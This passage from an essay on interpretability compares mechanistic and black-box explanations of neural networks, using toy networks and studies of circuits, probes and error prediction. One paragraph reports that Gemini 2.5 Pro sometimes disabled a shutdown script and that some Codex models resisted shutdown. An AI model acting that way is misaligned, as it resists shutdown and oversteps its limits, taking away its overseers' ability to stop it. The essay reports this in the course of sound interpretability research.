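The lending network shows how much an experimenter can learn by changing only the inputs. Suppose that in the recorded applications, debt payments fall steadily as the credit score rises, from 3,000 dollars at a score of 600 to 1,000 dollars at 700. The network's answer then changes at 660, and the rule "approve above 660" fits every recorded case. But the rule wrongly predicts refusal for a new applicant with a score of 640 and payments of 1,000 dollars. By holding payments at 1,000 dollars and varying the score, the experimenter finds the correct threshold of 620 without recording any neurons.

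Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a similar test on a large model in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems and had been told that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. The team then ran a causal experiment that treated the model as a black box. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model always complied. The same wording may not work elsewhere, and the team notes that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with it.

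The opposite combination, internal but correlational, is also common. A probe, for example, is a classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment we might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents the word. In the lending network with payments at 1,000 dollars, neuron B is active only for approved applicants, so its activation would help a probe predict approval even though the neuron has no effect on the threshold.

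Millière and Buckner list three conditions for saying that a pattern of activation represents a feature. The pattern has to carry information about the feature, influence the model's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be able to misrepresent the feature. A standard probe gives evidence only for the first condition.

A neuron's response curve falls between the rows of the table. Millière and Buckner use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays the same. In a sweep, the experimenter intervenes on the input and only observes the neuron, so the curve shows only how the feature affects the neuron.

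Suppose a test of the argument compares a patched circuit with a regression on past decisions. If the circuit predicts better, the reason could be the interventions, the use of the network's internals, or both. A fairer test would compare the circuit with a rule based on equally careful sweeps of the network's answers. The DeepMind team once expected methods to be more reliable simply because they use internals, but now sees no "inherent rigour that comes from working with internals".

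### A response curve is also a sample

An experimenter who can record a hidden neuron's output but can't see the network's weights knows only how the neuron responded to the inputs somebody chose. Extending its response curve to new inputs is therefore as risky as extending a record of the network's answers. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron shared a compelling pattern. In a different dataset, the pattern disappeared and the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence.

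The weights partly answer this objection. The threshold formula for a first-layer neuron works for every baseline, including untested ones. For a deeper ReLU neuron, it works wherever we know which earlier neurons are on. A mechanistic account can therefore generalise further than a response curve if it includes the connections that produce the curve. The objection still applies to an account that consists only of labelled curves.

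Researchers can also rebuild the mechanism. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* sets out a strategy that philosophers of science developed largely from biology. Decomposition breaks a system's behaviour into smaller functions, localisation finds the part that carries out each function, and recomposition combines the findings into a working model. Rabiza uses the curve detectors as a main example, as do Kästner and Crook. One of the researchers studying these detectors traced the neurons' connections back to the input, then set the weights of a new network by hand so that it followed the same steps, combining simple edge filters into lines and lines into curves. The new network and the original responded very similarly to the same images.

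A hand-built network gives a prediction for any image, so others can test it on images outside the recorded curves. It is therefore much better evidence than the curves alone, although it covers only one function in the early layers of an old image classifier. Rabiza doubts that researchers can usually reach this kind of explanation by studying one neuron at a time, because a neuron's simple arithmetic doesn't show what it contributes to the whole network. Circuits and patterns of activation are often better units to study.

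### Neurons that take over on new inputs

Fixed weights don't guarantee that the same neurons will matter on every input. In the lending network, removing neuron B changes neither the threshold of 620 nor the threshold of 670. An analyst who had tested only those two levels of debt payments could reasonably leave B out and explain the network's decisions by neuron A alone. The table compares that explanation with the straight line fitted to the same two thresholds:

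| Debt payments | Network's threshold | Fitted line | Neuron A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | 620 | 620 | 620 |
| 2,000 dollars | 670 | 670 | 670 |
| 4,000 dollars | 735 | 770 | 770 |
| 6,000 dollars | 770 | 870 | 870 |

The mechanistic explanation makes exactly the same wrong predictions as the correlation. With payments of 4,000 dollars, the decision changes at a score where B is on, and A and B each supply half of the 0.7 needed for approval. With payments of 6,000 dollars, A is still off at the threshold, and B supplies the full 0.7. The weights are the same in both cases, but the explanation described only the part of the network that mattered in the original tests.

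The analyst with access to the weights does have one advantage, which is being able to work out in advance where the explanation based on neuron A is safe. Neuron B has no weight on debt payments, so it switches on at 700 for every applicant. The explanation is therefore safe below 700 and needs checking above it. The analyst couldn't learn this from the fitted line. This is perhaps the best case for looking inside the network, since an incomplete explanation is still useful when we know its limits. But to find those limits, the analyst has to examine the neurons that the explanation leaves out.

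Finding mechanisms that generalise is hard in a large model. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to perform a particular task, but the group performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly. *Trading places* mentions that simplified, low-dimensional descriptions of a network's activity can similarly summarise its behaviour well on the training data but fail on a new distribution.

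Checking a circuit completely may be impossible. Silencing every combination of ten neurons takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 experiments, and for 100 neurons the number exceeds 10³⁰. *Trading places* cites theoretical results that fully understanding a circuit requires, in the worst case, a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The same difficulty applies to approximate understanding. The essay concludes that the standard tools of neuroscience may not be powerful enough for artificial networks, a worry also raised by the study of the game-playing microprocessor.

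Defenders answer that artificial networks are unusually easy to study. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, observes that they are closed, deterministic systems built by people, and that biologists persist with systems that are much harder to work with. Kästner and Crook add that researchers know all the weights and can carry out any intervention precisely. These replies make partial understanding more plausible, but they do not remove the exponential bound. Typical cases may also be much easier than the worst case. The number of straight segments in a ReLU network can also grow exponentially with depth, yet the exact methods for finding them often finish within seconds. It is an open question whether circuits in language models are also much easier to analyse in practice than in the worst case.

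### One network, thousands of explanations

More than one explanation may pass every test on the available inputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

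They cut out each circuit, ran it as a separate network, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each of these, they then counted the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. The average was 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

Méloux and colleagues then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms. One computes "at least one input is 1" and "the inputs are not both 1", and the other computes "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1". Each then combines its two answers. The researchers searched for neurons that behaved like these intermediate steps under interchange interventions, and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. In Alpaca, some algorithms had matched better than others that gave identical answers, but here interchange interventions couldn't distinguish between the two.

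Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the second.

A small invented network shows why this threatens predictions on new inputs. It has four ReLU neurons:

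- Neuron 1: ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- Neuron 2: ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- Neuron 3: ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- Neuron 4: ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is half of neuron 1, plus half of neuron 2, plus half of neuron 3, minus neuron 4. The network answers 1 if the output is above 0.25.

| Inputs | Output of neurons 1 and 2 | Output of neurons 3 and 4 | Output of the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
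| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the four XOR problems, either pair of neurons gives the right answer without the other, so each is a perfect circuit. For inputs of 0.5 and 0.5, the first pair (neurons 1 and 2) gives 0 and the second gives 1. The network also gives 1, so an explanation based on neurons 1 and 2 fails on this input. Checking only the answers to the original four problems could not have ruled out this explanation.

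One of several responses Méloux and colleagues consider is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. In physics, two formulations of classical mechanics assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions, so physicists don't have to choose between them. This works when the explanations agree everywhere, but the two circuits above agree only on the familiar inputs. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because each circuit has two neurons. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

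Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test that can help. It requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out. Both circuits would fail, because removing either pair lowers the output from 1 to 0.5 when exactly one input is 1. An experimenter would notice this only by recording the size of the output, not just the answer. The only explanation that passes includes all four neurons, and it also correctly predicts the network's output on the new input.

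Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has a unique underlying explanation in its learned internal structure, which researchers try to match. The XOR results are compatible with this view if the usual tests are too weak to identify that explanation. But the view does little to help a researcher who has found one of 45,543 explanations determine whether it is the right one.

These networks are tiny, and language models may differ. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at a larger scale should show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits while searching only the last few layers. A mechanistic explanation therefore needs testing on new inputs, like any other hypothesis. Correlations are no safer, because rules fitted to behaviour aren't unique either.

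### One behaviour, many mechanisms

A related objection is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realisation. One XOR network might contain only neurons 1 and 2, and another only neurons 3 and 4. A correct explanation of the first would be wrong about the second, even if the two agreed on all four standard problems. The argument relies on the fixed weights of a single network, so it gives no reason to expect an explanation to remain correct when a company replaces one model with the next.

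Kästner and Crook are more hopeful. They cite the contravariance principle of Cao and Yamins (2021), which implies that systems able to perform complex tasks efficiently should come to work in similar ways, because fewer mechanisms can solve a hard problem than an easy one. Developers are also converging on similar designs, which limits the structures that training can produce. Insights into one language model may therefore transfer to others.

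The XOR experiments offer slight support. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of the same size on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no significant change. But they counted explanations of each network, while the principle concerns similarity between networks. The work on arithmetic neurons is more relevant because Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in four models. This suggests some convergence, though two of the four were poor at subtraction.

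### What each side wants from an explanation

Philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation defend different parts of the argument. Millière and Buckner mainly defend the bottom row of the two-by-two table, since they object that probing involves no intervention. Kästner and Crook, like Rabiza, mainly defend the right-hand column, because they want to know how a network works as a whole. They don't want to abolish simpler methods. Kästner and Crook accept that mechanistic research takes more time and money, and that it may be worthwhile only where mistakes are serious.

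Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as explanation that concerns the model itself, refers to things that exist in it, traces causes step by step, and is falsifiable. They also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and think the field depends on it. They allow that a model may sometimes rely on memorised answers or faulty heuristics instead. Then even a perfect explanation might reveal little that carries over to new inputs, because the network has learned nothing general.

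Hendrycks and Hiscott reject explaining networks by building up from neurons and circuits, which they compare to forecasting the weather by following every molecule. They describe the returns from a decade of interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent". They recommend representation engineering, which also looks inside the network, but finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them to change what a model does. Their disagreement with the philosophers is therefore largely about the right level of description. *The Limited Upside of Interpretability*, a forum post, similarly argues that coarse-grained models have a realistic chance of making robust but limited predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

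Potts disputes that interpretability has achieved nothing, and lists cases in which analysing a network led to a better one. He concedes more on safety, saying that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on extensive adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as situations become more consequential and adversarial. That is close to the first step of the argument, but he offers it as a reason to develop better methods and doesn't claim that the present ones already generalise.

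The DeepMind team takes the most practical position. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Neel Nanda explained that his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks partly because it had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable units to generalise better to unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. The team now judges a method by whether it helps with a concrete task, and first tries simple methods such as changing the prompt. The task can be as modest as predicting the effect of an intervention and then checking the result. The team counts a correct prediction as evidence of understanding, whether or not the method involved looking inside the network.

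## Experiments on predicting behaviour with unfamiliar inputs

Huang and colleagues tested part of this argument directly. They changed the wording or format of five tasks and tried to predict whether each of a language model's answers to the changed versions was correct. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024.

### Five tasks and ten changes

| Task | What the model has to do | Changes, with accuracy before and after |
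|---|---|---|
| Price range | Judge whether a price lies between two bounds | New currency sign (96% to 91%); typos (96% to 80%) |
| Names | Give the name that appears only once in a sentence | Chinese names (98% to 83%); reworded as a story (98% to 71%) |
| Cities | Name the country a city is in | Japanese labels (90% to 86%); different examples in the prompt (90% to 78%) |
| Multiple choice | Answer exam questions from 57 tests | Options called Alfa, Bravo and so on (65% to 60%); a fifth, distracting option (65% to 55%) |
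| Harry Potter | Hide all knowledge of the books, as instructed | Longer passages (97% to 96%); reworded question (97% to 92%) |

None of the changes affects how to solve the task, which is still to check whether a price lies between two bounds. The changed prompts are new to the predictors but perhaps not to Llama, which may well have been trained on text with typos and other currencies. Huang and colleagues also picked changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy, so the ten changes are not a random sample of the unusual inputs a model receives in use.

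### How they scored the predictors

Each predictor scores every answer, giving higher scores to answers that look correct. Huang and colleagues compared predictors by AUC-ROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and three wrong ones score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. The correct answer scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

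Half of the answers in each test set were wrong, far more than in ordinary use. Suppose a predictor flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. In a balanced set, seven of every eight flagged answers are wrong. With the new currency sign, though, the model is right 91% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the predictor would flag 63 wrong ones and 91 correct ones, so most of its warnings would be false alarms.

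### Checking for the usual mechanism

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model used its usual mechanism to reach an answer. For the price task, they started from the two yes-or-no variables that Wu and colleagues found in Alpaca: whether the price is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound. In Llama, they located the first in layers 8 to 10 and the second in layers 11 and 12, both at the whole-number part of the price. They found the directions that hold these variables by training on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly.

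Suppose the model answers "yes" to a question with an unfamiliar currency sign. The check could then go like this:

1. Assume that the usual mechanism produced the answer. Both variables should then be true.
2. Take a familiar question in which the price is below the lower bound, so that the correct answer is "no".
3. Run the model on the familiar question, but replace the activations that hold the lower-bound variable with those from the new question. The answer should change to "yes".
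4. Repeat this with other familiar questions, and do the same for the upper bound.
5. Use the share of expected answers as the score.

A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the variables in their usual form, so the method predicts a mistake. But the method can miss a mistake if, for example, the model clearly represents a price as above the lower bound when it is really below, because the copied activations will produce "yes" just as reliably. We could catch this by working out the variables from the prompt instead of from the model's answer, but then we would already know the correct answer.

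Huang and colleagues also tried value probing, which takes less compute. They trained a classifier to predict the variable's value from the same directions and used the classifier's certainty as the score. Activations near the boundary between "above the bound" and "below the bound" get low scores, and activations unlike any in the familiar prompts can too.

### The price task with a new currency

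The main competitors were the model's output confidence, based on the probabilities of the tokens it produced, and probes trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones. These are the AUC-ROC scores for the price task:

| Predictor | Familiar prompts | New currency sign |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the causal variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
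| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe on the last token did better than counterfactual simulation on familiar prompts but much worse after the change. Performance on familiar prompts was therefore a poor guide to which predictor would do better after the change.

The probe in the third row used the directions that hold the causal variables, yet it also lost most of its advantage. Knowing which directions to probe helped a little, and intervening helped much more. These results fit the distinction between observing and intervening better than a simple contrast between looking inside a network and studying it from outside.

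The score of 0.856 also depends on how the researchers read the model's reply. Llama often writes an explanation before its answer, and this version of counterfactual simulation finds the "yes" or "no" in the text. Another version uses the probabilities of the first tokens in the reply, and it scored only 0.624 with the new currency sign, about the same as output confidence. However, finding the answer in the text doesn't explain the whole advantage, because the model's confidence in that "yes" or "no" scored only 0.544.

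Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over the earlier baselines. With Chinese names, it scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the best confidence measure.

A further experiment on cities varied how much the change hurt the model. Each prompt began with two example cities from the same country, and Huang and colleagues varied the country. The table shows five of the seven countries, with the best confidence measure for each:

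| Country of the example cities | Model's accuracy | Output confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

The two methods predict equally well when unfamiliar inputs barely affect the model. As the model's accuracy falls, confidence becomes a less reliable predictor, while counterfactual simulation remains about as reliable as before. We would expect this pattern if the causal variables are more stable, and it is harder to explain in other ways than a single good score would be.

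### Where confidence does as well or better

When Huang and colleagues lengthened the passages in the Harry Potter task, the model's confidence in its answer tokens scored 0.931, compared with 0.860 for counterfactual simulation. When they reworded the question instead, the same confidence measure fell to 0.491, no better than guessing. Confidence in the first tokens scored higher for the reworded question (0.739) than for longer passages (0.626), so a user would have had to know in advance which measure to trust.

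Confidence also did slightly better on familiar multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.810 against 0.785. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions share little except their format, so the known mechanism covers only how the model picks an option. More generally, they found that confidence works well when a task relies on memory and allows only a few possible answers.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar division. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94, while methods based on the model's output scored between 0.44 and 0.64. On three ordinary question sets, the model's own estimate that its answer was true scored 0.93 to 0.95, about as well as an internal measure. The paper explains the difference by arguing that a model can be confident in a misconception, so its output reflects what it believes even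 when the belief is false. Internal signals may therefore be most useful when a model is confidently wrong.

*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) makes small changes to a model's activations, which probes only observe, and measures how sensitive the model's answer is to those changes. The method needed no examples labelled as correct or wrong, and on five question sets, wrong answers were more sensitive on average than correct ones. This result supports using interventions to detect mistakes, though changing activations is a different test from changing the format of a task.

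### What Huang and colleagues did not test

Their causal variables are subspaces, sets of directions that can each involve many neurons. Nobody swept an input feature to find them, and the experiments didn't predict where any threshold would lie. The results therefore support the general idea that causes generalise better than correlations, but they provide little evidence about explanations that consist of neurons and their response curves.

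The method also has to run the model on each new prompt and record its activations, which makes it closer to a monitor than to an explanation that predicts the answer from the prompt alone. A natural black-box baseline for monitoring would be to ask the model the same question in several ways and check whether the answers agree. Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with this baseline or any other that changes the input.

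Sets of directions with stronger causal effects in interchange interventions generally predicted correctness better. But some directions in earlier layers had strong effects and still predicted poorly on changed inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Probes were another exception when the researchers reworded the names task. A probe on activations outside the causal variable scored 0.749, while the same kind of probe on the causal variable scored 0.665.

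*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises a more basic worry, that a causal variable may exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it. More powerful search methods increase this risk because they can fit the peculiarities of their data. Counterfactual simulation treats the variable's absence on other inputs as a sign that the answer is wrong.

### The same neurons in sums, stories and code

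Work by Naganna and colleagues is closer to the topic of single neurons. They tested whether the neurons a model uses for plain arithmetic are also the ones it uses when the same problem appears as a word problem or as Python code. Llama-3-8B answered 75% of their multiplication problems correctly as plain arithmetic, 97% as code and 65% as word problems.

For each format, they ranked neurons in the later layers by how much patching them changed the answer, then kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. The overlap was greatest when they took the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer from each format, which suggests that the formats share a small core of neurons and that other neurons are more specific to one format. Removing the shared neurons reduced performance far more than removing the same number of random ones. For addition and subtraction, keeping roughly 100 to 500 shared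 neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the model's performance, as long as the earlier layers and the attention heads stayed intact.

The most striking experiment used problems that the model solved in one format and got wrong in another. Naganna and colleagues took the shared neurons' activations from the successful run and copied them into the failed one, at the last token before the answer. When the failed problem was a bare sum, this repaired:

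- over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, with about 50 neurons per layer
- 80 to 85% of failures in multiplication
- about 90% of failures in division when the activations came from a word problem, and a less consistent share when they came from code

Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none of the failures. Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures happen because the same neurons are in the wrong state, not because the model uses different neurons for different formats.

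The random control shows that these neurons matter, but copying their activations may have passed on a finished answer from the successful run instead of repairing the calculation. All of the neurons are in layers 16 and above, and a simple classifier can read the answer from the model's activations from about layer 19. The design also includes donors with different numbers, to test whether the repair depends on the particular problem. But such a donor would carry the wrong answer, so its failure to repair anything would fit both explanations. Copying activations only from layers before the answer is readable would better separate the two.

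The transfer also isn't a prediction, because the researchers had to know that the model solved the problem in the other format before they could make the repair. They chose the neurons using only prompts that were answered correctly. The study covered three related models, three tidy formats and whole-number arithmetic.

The labels for these neurons, such as "result between 150 and 180", are less stable across formats than the neurons themselves. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 54% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same families in all three formats. This agreement is modest but far above chance, since the figure was about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

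### Predicting which sums will fail

A more recent study does try to predict failures. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same problems in digits and in words. The typical model answered 87% correctly in digits, 36% in English words, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

For each model, they used problems written in digits to find the 1% of neurons that contributed most to its answers. They then measured how much those neurons contributed when the model read a problem written in words. In English, a higher contribution went with a correct answer in 12 of the 13 models, with a typical correlation of 0.38. The measure predicts failure better than success, because answers were almost always wrong when the neurons contributed little, but only more likely to be right when they contributed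 a lot.

In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared this measure with other predictors by the share of the variation in correctness that each explained:

| Language | Contribution of the digit neurons | Uncertainty in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

The neurons predicted behaviour at least as well as probes trained on thousands of labelled problems, and they required no labels. But the model's uncertainty about its next token was as good a predictor as the neurons in English and clearly better in the other two languages. The neurons added information that the other predictors lacked, so using the neurons and uncertainty together is more useful than using either alone.

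De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say what the neurons compute, and have no theory of when the relationship should hold. They identified a set of neurons that matters, which is only the first part of a mechanistic explanation. Still, it is encouraging that neurons identified using digits carried information about problems in Spanish.

### When a neuron's meaning depends on the dataset

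The older evidence is less favourable. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (April 2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described the result that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite against explanations of single neurons. Bolukbasi's team ran BERT on four collections of sentences and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most strongly activated a given neuron.

The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In a collection drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences described events on particular dates, and in a collection of novels, they described characters taking objects out of bags and pockets. Each set would have supported a confident label for the neuron, but the three labels would have had nothing in common.

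Neuron 221 was typical. Two people independently judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held a neuron's top-activating sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions in BERT's activation space gave patterns just as often, so using directions instead of neurons doesn't avoid the problem.

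Bolukbasi and colleagues propose several causes. The four collections occupy different regions of activation space, so their top sentences do too. Sentences close together in this space tend to be similar, so the top ten often share something that has little to do with the neuron. People also readily see patterns that aren't there.

A few patterns held in all four datasets. For each neuron and each common word, the researchers checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. This was true of roughly a quarter of the pairs in any single dataset, but only 1.9% in all four. A pattern found in one dataset therefore usually did not hold in all the others.

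This evidence has limits here because the "neurons" were the 768 numbers in BERT's final output for a sentence, which don't pass through an activation function and so have no built-in threshold. The researchers also looked at the sentences that gave each neuron its highest values, a shortcut with known weaknesses, rather than varying one feature at a time. Their advice to test an interpretation on several datasets still applies to response curves.

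*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) later tried to avoid datasets altogether by adjusting an artificial input until it activated a neuron as strongly as possible. For 924 neurons, these inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word produced only 1.3. The artificial inputs didn't closely resemble any word. This shows that single neurons don't stand for words, and that the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can be very different from any it receives in practice.

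### Simplified models that stop matching

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, December 2023) tested whether simplified versions of a network continue to behave like the original on new inputs. This bears directly on the weakest step of the argument, which goes from a network's weights to a shorter description of what they do.

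The researchers trained a small two-layer language model on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. After "([]", for example, the only closing bracket that fits is ")". The model was almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting than it had seen in training.

The second layer finds the opening bracket that still needs closing by comparing lists of 32 numbers at different positions. Friedman and colleagues reduced these lists to the few dimensions that varied most in the training data, as many interpretability researchers do. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, its predictions often differed from the original's and were usually worse. Someone who had studied only the simplified model would therefore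 have expected the original to fail on new arrangements that it in fact handled correctly.

Another simplification, which didn't depend on the training data, made the model attend only to the position with the highest attention weight instead of spreading its attention across positions. The simplified model matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. An explanation based on it would have overstated how well the original handles deeper nesting, and testing only on new arrangements wouldn't have revealed this.

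Friedman and colleagues repeated the first kind of simplification in larger models trained on Java code. The simplified models matched the originals less closely on programming languages the models hadn't been trained on, though not on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest for tasks that need precision, such as copying a name from earlier in the code. For one attention head, the simplified and original models agreed on 75% of repeated words in Java and as few as 61% in another language.

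One likely reason for the mismatch is that a feature can vary little in familiar data and still be essential for unfamiliar data. Summarising a response curve by its midpoint and width carries the same risk, because it leaves out small bumps that may matter from another baseline. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They expect simplifying a whole circuit could make the mismatch worse.

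### Circuits found on different data

Studies from 2026 have examined the same question for circuits and propose different remedies. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can change which circuit a search finds, and that a circuit found with photographs of crocodiles on land may work poorly for crocodiles in water. It proposes a method that guarantees a degree of stability, and reports that the resulting circuits are smaller and work better on unfamiliar images. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also finds that circuits from one version of a task can work poorly on another. It suggests grouping examples that the model seems to process in the same way and finding a circuit for each group.

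Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare tokens also worked with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

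These findings may not conflict, because changing how common a token is leaves the structure of the task the same, while putting a crocodile in water changes much of the image. Makou and colleagues also show that the result depends on how we test a circuit. Some tests keep every outgoing connection from a selected component, including ones the search rejected. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit can therefore seem to generalise because the test restores most of the network.

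### A protocol for a fair comparison

None of these experiments compares a mechanistic explanation of a threshold with an equally careful black-box one. Such a comparison could go as follows:

1. **Choose what to predict.** For a threshold, this should be the value at which the network's answer changes from each new baseline.
2. **Choose the new inputs first.** Somebody who is building neither explanation should select several kinds of change, including some that barely affect the network's accuracy.
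3. **Give both sides equal data.** They should get the same examples and the same number of runs, with every patched run counted. If one side may run sweeps, so may the other.
4. **Fix both explanations in advance.** Each side writes down a procedure that turns an input into a prediction, including any cutoffs and the rule for reading the network's answer. Nobody may adjust it afterwards.
5. **Allow equal access to the new inputs.** Ideally, neither side runs the network on them. If the mechanistic side may record activations, the black-box side should get as many runs to try reworded or slightly altered versions.
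6. **Score both on the same new inputs.** Report the scores on familiar inputs as well, to show how much each explanation loses.
7. **Repeat the comparison.** Use different samples of the original data and more than one network, since a single circuit or fitted rule may be unrepresentative.

Huang and colleagues met several of these conditions. They tested every predictor on the same prompts and chose its settings using familiar data. But the predictors didn't have equal resources. Output confidence needed hardly any, the probes needed examples of mistakes, and counterfactual simulation needed an algorithm from earlier research, 10,000 training pairs and several runs for each answer.

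The third condition can change the result completely. In the lending network, a straight line fitted to thresholds at two levels of debt payments was wrong by 100 points at payments of 6,000 dollars. Suppose the black-box analyst instead gets 99 runs. Eleven runs are enough to check both ends of the range from 500 to 850 and then find a threshold to within a point by bisection, so the analyst can find the threshold at nine levels of debt payments, from zero to 8,000 dollars, and join the results with straight lines.

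An analyst with the weights can work out the exact answer, with d again in thousands of dollars:

| Debt payments | Exact threshold |
|---|---|
| Up to 2,600 dollars | 570 + 50d |
| 2,600 to 5,400 dollars | 635 + 25d |
| Above 5,400 dollars | 770 |

The joined lines are off by at most about 7 points, even though the black-box analyst has not examined any neurons. Most of the mechanism's apparent advantage over the original line was due to the shortage of data.

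If the threshold depended on ten other features instead of one, testing nine levels of each in every combination would take about 3.5 billion baselines. The black-box analyst would have to guess which combinations matter, while the mechanistic analyst could use the weights to identify them. A network with many interacting features is therefore a better test of the argument than one with two, provided that the mechanistic analyst can still write down the explanation.
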